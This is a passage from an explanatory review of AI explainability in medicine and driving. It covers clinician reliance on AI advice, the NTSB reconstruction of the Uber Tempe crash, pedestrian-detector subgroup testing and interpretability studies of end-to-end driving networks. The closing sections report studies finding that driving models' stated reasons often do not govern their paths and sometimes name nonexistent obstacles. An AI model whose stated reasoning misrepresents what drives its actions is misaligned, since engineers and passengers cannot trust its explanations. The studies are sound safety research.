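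Not all clinicians rely on AI this much. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) contrasts its own participants, mostly nurses, with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study who relied little on AI advice. Its own participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them. Clinicians' stated trust in a model may therefore not predict how often they will follow it.

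### Evidence from other medical images

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-image models. They judged only eight to have a low "risk of bias", which here means the risk that flaws in a study distorted its results. The median study included only ten clinicians.

In 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, explanations made clinicians more trusting. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. An explanation that raises trust without helping people spot errors could make a biased model more dangerous.

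One of the eight stronger studies asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The predictions improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but adding the maps did not improve it significantly further. When the maps led neurosurgeons to change their decisions, 31% of the changes were wrong.

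Other studies found similarly little benefit from heatmaps. In a hospital emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. In a study of breast cancer with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations led to lower accuracy than the simplest version of the tool. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but excluded it from its main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

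Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. In another, showing 16 readers similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The largest of these studies found that people preferred counterfactual images to saliency maps, and reported advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, its 118 participants were not medical experts. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it on clinicians at close to the scale of the Michigan trial. The review omits that trial, which had more than half as many participants as all 51 of the review's studies combined.

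### Faulty explanations of insulin doses

In the Michigan trial, the predictions were wrong and the heatmaps gave a clue to why. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the effect of false explanations. Its model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and each dose is explained by a version of Shapley values that includes pairs of features.

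Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 cases in three conditions. The error is the average difference, in units of insulin, between the clinicians' doses and those chosen by a panel of three specialists.

| Condition | Average error | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the error compared with the recommended dose alone. The improvement over working without AI was significant for junior clinicians but not for senior ones, although both groups became more confident.

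For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations, so that one feature's contribution appeared beside another's name. Specialists checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians. The AI helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that clinicians read explanations and that bad ones can mislead them. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who recognised the explanation as nonsense and became less confident could also have scored lower. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

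The way the researchers improved the genuine explanations raises a different problem. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team added constraints that penalised those conflicting with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after their insulin was cut. According to the original explanation, this lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained version, it raised the dose. The share of explanation items that specialists considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

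But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model really did lower the dose for that reason, the new explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. So doctors' agreement with an explanation is a poor measure of how faithful it is to the model. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was useful because it conflicted with what doctors knew.

### What clinicians want to know

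Clinicians may not see looking for such faults as their job. Mingels (2026) published a new analysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians were less interested in how a model works than in when to use it, how to act on its output and how it fits into their work. Their needs also varied with their role, so a single type of explanation is unlikely to suit everyone.

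The clinicians largely left it to institutions to make sure a tool was trustworthy, and they reported having little legal or organisational support when they were unsure about an output or found an error. Sixteen interviews in one country can't establish how common these views are, but the views fit the trial's results. Jabbour likewise recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians. If a bias gets through anyway, a clinician who notices it needs to be able to report it to someone with the authority to correct or withdraw the model.

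## Pedestrians a driving system fails to recognise

Developers of driving systems have also relied on a person to catch the software's errors, but that person may have only seconds to act. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's internal records to reconstruct what the system did as the car approached her.

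The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software worked in stages. The perception stage detected objects and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage assigned each object a likely goal, such as driving along its lane, and used that goal and the object's past positions to estimate its path. The planning stage then set the car's speed and steering to avoid a collision.

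### The last six seconds

At about 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right lane of a street with working lights. The woman was crossing from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The table shows how the system classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
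| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. One position can't show movement, so the system usually treated the newly classified object as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to record new positions, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system assumed that the vehicle or bicycle it had identified would travel along its lane. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but no predicted path entered the car's lane until 1.5 seconds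 before impact.

The system was also built on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. It assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere, although it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It might therefore have predicted her crossing if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did so. The NTSB attributes this in one passage to the missing crosswalk and a design that did not account for people crossing elsewhere, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The design assumption explains why the system had no crossing goal for her, but it is less clear why it would lead the system to classify her as a vehicle.

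At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman, whom it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded. When the second ended, the system still could not prevent a collision within its limits, and its design ruled out hard braking just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

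The logged speeds give a rough idea of how much the wrong predictions mattered. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Braking immediately could have stopped it in about 42 metres without exceeding its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to respond, the car might not have stopped in time, but braking that hard would at least have made the impact much slower.

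### What the separate modules revealed

Investigators could locate the fault because perception, prediction and planning were separate modules, and the system logged each one's output. The logs showed that the sensors had detected the woman in time, with no reported failures. But the system kept changing her classification, each change erased her tracking history, and the planner was responding to the wrong predicted path. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering would not produce these intermediate records unless its developers added them.

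The logs also helped identify specific repairs. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the newer software, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

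The replay is a form of counterfactual test, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the newer software contained other changes. Testing one rule change at a time, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the markers on an X-ray, would have shown which changes mattered. The new software also classified the woman correctly, so the replay can't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough by itself.

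Modular logs record what each module produced but not how, so they don't show why the perception module alternated between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Finding out would require experiments on the classifier, such as removing the bicycle from the sensor data or changing the angle at which the woman appeared.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because she was looking at her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. In a test four nights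 later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague dressed similarly to the woman from 637 feet away.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People tend to pay less attention to automation that usually works, an effect called automation complacency, and the investigators found that Uber had done too little to counter it. Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

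Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre reconstructed the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

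Uber had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and were trained to avoid them, but its software did not properly handle them. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and the investigators listed its inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. They also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The investigators couldn't identify most of these causes from the logs and found them through interviews, phone records and company documents.

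### Which pedestrians detectors miss

One crash can't show whether a system fails more often for some groups of people. Researchers study this by labelling the people in a set of images and comparing a detector's errors between groups, a method called subgroup testing. A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The box normally counts as correct if its overlap with the person's true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the share of people without a correct box.

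An early study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), tested 33 methods, most of which predated deep learning. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The test included only about 40 children, and the photographs were not taken from cars.

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran a larger test of eight neural-network detectors on four datasets of images from cars. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. The table gives the average miss rates from the paper's October 2024 revision.

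| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The night-time figure for children is less precise because it comes from only about 70 children. The detectors missed men and women at nearly equal rates by day, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often.

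The findings on skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often, a result publicised in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). In the revised version, detectors missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average, which is not statistically significant, though the difference was significant for three detectors. The revised findings conflict with a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues, which found that detectors did worse on darker skin. All the skin-tone labels came from a single dataset, so the question remains open. The age gap is much more credible because it barely changed between versions, from 19.7 to 20.1 points.

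The gap between a detector's miss rates for children and adults is a poor guide to its safety. CSP had the smallest gap, 12.7 points, but missed 50% of the children, while Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 21.4 points and missed 27%. Brandão similarly found in 2019 that the best detector missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best one.

These are research detectors, and carmakers don't publish details of theirs. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers on the larger study, argues in GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that commercial systems probably share the problem because they usually build on the same open-source software. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing those systems. Brandão points out that a driving system may also use lidar, and that it gets several chances to detect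 a person as the car approaches. In Tempe the extra chances helped little, because the system kept discarding its record of the woman's movement.

Crash investigations could provide some evidence about newer commercial systems. The NTSB opened an investigation into a Waymo driverless car's crash in Santa Monica, California, and US regulators began their own evaluation of the crash in January 2026. The NTSB's notice does not yet give a cause.

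### Comparing people of equal image height

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in images. They show that both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, but they don't compare children with adults of the same height in the image. The following invented example shows what such a comparison could reveal.

| Height in the image | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
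|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 pixels | 80 of 200 (40%) | 63 of 140 (45%) | 5 points |
| Over 100 pixels | 80 of 800 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 5 points |
| All | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 20 points |

Overall, the detector's miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Among people of similar image height, the gap is only 5 points. The other 15 points arise because 70% of the children are in the smaller group, compared with 20% of the adults. If the children had the same mix of heights as the adults, the detector would miss 21% of them (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 15%).

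This helps engineers choose a remedy. To reduce the 15 points, they could try sharper cameras or a detector that handles small objects better. The remaining 5 points must come from something else, such as children's posture or a shortage of children in the training data.

However, the smaller gap doesn't mean that children are nearly as safe as adults. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. If a detector can find only people who look at least that tall, a car at 45 mph (about 20 metres per second) has 1.5 seconds to react to the adult but only 1 second for the child. Comparing people at equal distances measures this danger better, but comparing them at equal image heights helps to explain it.

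Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children had distorted their results. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the age gap remained. But a miss rate is a proportion within one group, so removing adults at random shouldn't change it much. The check doesn't show whether the detectors do badly on children because they were trained on too few of them. To find out, researchers would have to train the same detector on data with different numbers of children.

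### Pose and obstruction

Besides image height, groups could differ in pose and in how much of the body is obstructed. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, and records whether each one is visible. The researchers used these points to sort people by pose automatically, for example counting a person's legs as apart if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees.

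On average, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, as the woman in Tempe was.

Obstruction had a larger effect. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for part of the head. These effects overlap, because a parked car usually hides the hips, knees and ankles together.

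The researchers repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall. None of the pose differences reversed, and their averages changed by less than 1.5 points, so small image size doesn't explain them. The study has no labels for age, gender or skin tone, so it can't show how much pose or obstruction contributes to the gaps between those groups, but it does show that a fair comparison should take both into account. For instance, a parked car that hides an adult's legs might hide most of a child, and children may run or bend down more often.

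Matching people on all these features would require far more data. Dividing Li and colleagues' 591 children into four height ranges, three viewing directions and two leg positions would give 24 groups of about 25 children each. In a group that small, a miss rate near 44% would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the difference in miss rates between children and adults.

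### What subgroup testing can and can't find

Subgroup testing needs only a model's outputs and a label for each person, so it works on an opaque model that an outsider can't examine. It revealed the age gap in detection without anyone having to identify the features the detectors used. Unlike a saliency map, it also measures how often the errors happen.

The result depends on the tester's settings. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers set a threshold below which the system ignores the box. For one detector in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study, raising this threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the gap between leg positions from 2.9 to 10.8 points. With a lower threshold, a detector would find more people but raise more false alarms, the problem that had led Uber to delay emergency braking. A disparity measured at one threshold may therefore not apply to a car that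 uses another.

As with the shortcut audits, the tester has to choose the groups in advance. A tester who compared only children with adults would not have discovered that detectors do worse on people seen from the side. A gap in performance between groups also doesn't show whether the detector lacks training examples, struggles with small images or relies on a shortcut. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to make controlled changes to the images or the training data.

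The sensors in the Tempe crash detected the woman, but the system failed to keep track of her movement. This was the main fault, and a miss-rate test on single images would probably not have exposed it, because it becomes visible only over a sequence of observations. A suitable test would have included people walking bicycles across the road away from crosswalks, and checked whether the system predicted, in time for the car to stop, that they would cross its lane.

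## End-to-end driving networks: internal features and stated reasons

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car's software passed information between separate modules and logged it. Many newer systems replace those modules with an end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and produces a planned path. Training shapes most of the processing in between.

*AutoE2E* (2026), a paper from the Autoware Foundation, a group that develops open-source driving software, describes a fairly small example. Six cameras photograph the car's surroundings, and the network processes the current images together with those from seven earlier moments, half a second apart. It turns them into a grid seen from above, 180 metres long and 120 metres wide, in which each of 60,000 cells holds 256 numbers. It adds information from a map and the chosen route. A planner then reads parts of the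 grid and outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ (how sharply the path bends) for each of the next 64 tenths of a second. Simple formulas turn these into a speed v, a heading θ and a position (x, y):

vₜ = max(vₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt, 0)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + vₜκₜΔt

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt and yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the planner outputs an acceleration of −2 and a curvature of 0.02. A tenth of a second later, the car's speed is 9.8 metres per second, and it has moved 0.98 metres and turned by about 1.1 degrees.

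An engineer can check this last step by hand, but nothing before it is readable. The 256 numbers in a cell have no labels. Unlike the software in the Tempe car, the network doesn't record a classification or predicted path for each object.

Some end-to-end networks keep part of the old structure. UniAD, for example, also outputs detected objects, their tracks and forecasts of their movement. These outputs help engineers, but UniAD's parts also exchange internal features, so the plan may depend on information that the readable outputs don't show.

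### Finding features inside the network

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried to add a point inside finished networks where they can be inspected. They studied two networks, GTRS and iPad, which choose among many candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each of several requirements, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping to the lane, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The car follows the candidate with the best combined score.

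They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before these heads, where the network represents each candidate path as one list of numbers. The scores depend only on this list, which the autoencoder rewrites as a few active features, as in the clinical language models described earlier. They chose a version with 256 features, at most 64 of them active at once. Larger versions tended to spread simple information, such as the car's speed, over many features. They were also more likely to memorise individual drives, because the recordings contain many moments from the same drive.

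To name the features, Motzkus and Bernhard collected the scenes that activated each one most strongly and grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, and another to following other vehicles. They traced a feature's contribution back to the camera image, which gives a saliency map for that feature alone. They also removed individual inputs to see which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of the features, so the iPad network had apparently learned not to use it.

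A feature can be active without favouring the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for the yellow road markings found at left turns was strongly active, presumably because the car could have turned left, but it lowered the score for driving straight on. An engineer who looked only at which features were active would have missed this.

Many features still have no clear meaning. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the saliency maps can mislead when a feature represents lighting, weather or overall scene layout, because none of these has a single location in the image.

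### Attribution and activation patching

To find out which features affect which scores, the researchers first estimated the influence of every feature i on every head h:

αₕᵢ = (∂fₕ/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Here fₕ is the head's score, zᵢ is the feature's strength in this scene and z̄ᵢ is its average strength over the dataset. Suppose a "car ahead" feature has a strength of 3 in one scene and 1 on average, and that at a strength of 3 the progress score rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit. The feature's estimated influence is then 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. This method, called attribution patching, is fast because one calculation covers all the features. But it assumes the rate stays constant as the feature's strength changes, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as 3 to 1.

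They therefore tested the most influential features directly with activation patching. This replaces the feature's strength with its average, runs the head again and records how far the score moves:

effect = average of |fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

In the invented scene, the score might fall from 0.70 to 0.62, an effect of 0.08 instead of the estimated 0.2. The researchers kept only the links whose effect was large compared with the strongest link to the same head.

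The features for a car ahead influenced every head the researchers examined, including the one for traffic lights. A car standing close in front often means an intersection or a red light, so the network learned to associate such cars with them. This is a shortcut, since a car can also stop at a green light to let out a passenger. When they repeated the analysis for paths that would hit the car in front, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should.

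The patching shows that the traffic-light score depends on these features, but not that the shortcut ever makes the car misjudge a light. Removing the stopped car from images while leaving the light unchanged would test this.

### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then changed how GTRS drives without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and two other features were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero and measured the selected paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. Higher scores are better on every measure.

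| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524. Adding the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496 because its copy of the internal numbers is slightly inaccurate. The improvement of 0.096 is measured from this lower score, and the improvement over the original network is 0.069.

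Even that comparison is not clear-cut, because small inaccuracies in an autoencoder's copy can evidently move the score by several hundredths in either direction. Among the autoencoders tested, one with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with nothing suppressed, while one with 128 features lowered it to 0.418. Suppressing three randomly chosen features of similar strength would help to show how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

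The experiment is also stronger evidence for the value of editing than for interpretability. The researchers chose the features for their effect on the scores, not because they had recognised a particular mistake. They could explain one shortcut, in which the car ahead influenced the traffic-light score, but it involved a different feature, and the network already obeyed nearly all the lights in the benchmark.

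The suppressed version also made 16% less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard show examples in which it replaced risky, fast paths with more moderate ones that stayed in the lane. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so it would be useful to compare the suppressed version with the original network slowed by the same amount.

On a real road, this caution could have other consequences. NAVSIM's recorded road users don't react to the car, so a driver behind it can't become impatient or brake late. Small errors can also build up when each action determines what the cameras record next. A good result on recordings may guarantee little. The network in *AutoE2E* had the lowest average error of eight models tested on the same recorded scenes, at 0.74 metres over three seconds, but its first simulator test, in which it controlled the car continuously, revealed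 a failure. Suppressing the features needs to be tested in a simulator like this, and then in supervised driving, before anyone can say that it makes a car safer.

### Models that write a reason before acting

Other developers have tried to make end-to-end driving understandable with vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with a driving network to generate explanations in words. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with about 10 billion parameters, generates a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this text comes from the model itself, before the path.

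The model's design doesn't guarantee that the path depends on the meaning of the text, or that the text depends on what is really in the scene. Both are needed to support what passengers or engineers would naturally assume, that the truck caused the manoeuvre. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey published in 2026, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without requiring the path to depend on the text. The text could then be accurate and still have no influence on the driving.

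### Editing the stated reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four models whose driving path can in principle depend on the text they generate. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then continues with codes for movements. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5 pass the language model's internal activity to a separate path generator. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and compresses the result into one internal signal for its planner.

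The researchers kept the images fixed, edited the model's own text and let the model plan again. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or inserted one from another scene. For example, a decision to stop for a pedestrian could become an instruction to proceed because the road was clear.

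A path can also move because the wording changed, even if the meaning did not. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase in the same scene:

effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between the matching points of two planned paths. If changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, only 0.6 metres would count as a response to the meaning. (These numbers are invented.)

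An experiment by Uber's autonomous-vehicle researchers shows why this control matters. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION reacted to inserted text without responding to its meaning. They took a text after which ORION had braked and inserted it at other moments of a simulated drive. It shortened the planned path at 82% of those moments. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

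Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras and measured how far each path moved. The average shift was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that shift, calculated from their results. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and test scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
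|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on the decision stated in it. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes to the decision, but its largest response was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

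Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. The comparison with blanked cameras makes the models easier to compare, but it is a strict standard, since losing all sight of the road should matter more than one altered sentence. A more direct standard would be how far the path would move if the model followed the new text. A car at 10 metres per second travels 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed, but 25 metres if it brakes to a stop at 2 metres per second squared. Following an edit from "stop" to "proceed" would move the end of that car's path by 39 metres. Negating Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end by 2 metres on average. However, some edits only reversed a small sideways movement, which would need no more than 2 metres, so the average doesn't show how often the model followed the text.

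Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger effect for Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty road, they kept replacing the model's reasons with text about a car in the way. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than with the model's own text. On another road, the vehicle repeatedly got stuck after the model described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route in every trial. Reinserting the model's own text in the same way changed nothing, so the insertion procedure itself didn't cause these effects.

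The two studies are compatible. Alpamayo had learned from real roads, so CARLA's artificial images were probably less useful to it, which would have given the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits on that influence. They also found that the text had less influence when the images contained a conspicuous obstacle. This may be desirable in an emergency, because a wrong sentence shouldn't make a car ignore a pedestrian, but it also means that the stated reason may explain less of the car's behavior when the danger is obvious.

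### Removing objects from the scene

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depended on the scene. When a model mentioned an object, such as a stopped truck, they used software to find it in every relevant camera image, corrected its outline by hand and replaced it with a plausible background. They also removed its shadow and reflections, and discarded any scene in which other traces, such as the glow of a truck's lights, could still reveal it. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

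The models then generated new reasons, none of which treated the missing object as still present. This is good evidence that the named objects came from the images. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to move right because of a truck on the left. Without the truck, its new reason was to move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path barely changed.

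Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, studied the planned path without relying on the text. They removed detected objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1 (also called Alpamayo-R1). Among common object types, removing buses had the largest average effect (0.66 metres), followed by trucks (0.51), traffic lights (0.48), people (0.46) and cars (0.35). Among lights whose colour they could identify, removing red ones moved the path by 0.76 metres and removing green ones moved it by 0.23.

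These averages are plausible, but the results for individual objects were unstable. The model's planning includes a random element, and when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed among the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues think the model rarely relies on a single object, which makes sense if several objects provide the same information, as when one of two red lights is removed and the other remains.

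Random variation may explain much of the instability too. About 49% of the removals moved the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took, which is roughly what would happen if the changes were unrelated to accuracy. Repeating the test on unchanged images would show how far the path moves by chance. The model normally uses several cameras, but the researchers gave it a single still image from the front camera, so it may behave differently in a car.

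They then looked inside the model and found that in about 17% of cases, removing an object noticeably changed the accuracy of the path but barely changed the last piece of the language model's activity before the path generator took over. The information must have reached the generator by another route. An engineer who monitored only that point would miss these influences, and someone who read only the stated reason could also miss them.

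### Agreement between the reason and the path

An easier test is to compare a model's text with the path it produces. Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right, then checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but in the editing experiment, changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. This could be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both a reason for turning left and a path to the left, without either influencing the other. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in ORION, whose text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did, even though the text's meaning had no effect on the driving.

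Alpamayo's poor result may partly reflect how the researchers measured direction. They used the side on which the path ended, but on a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which the text announced a nudge to the left and the path ended 6.6 metres to the right. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text had announced. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns, for which the bend of the road matters less.

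Yu and colleagues found better agreement between the stated reasons and the driving paths when they allowed for the road's shape. They examined 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 100 of them reliable, meaning that the text described the scene accurately, proposed something safe and made sense. In 74 of those 100 cases, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. Most of the 50 unreliable reasons contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane.

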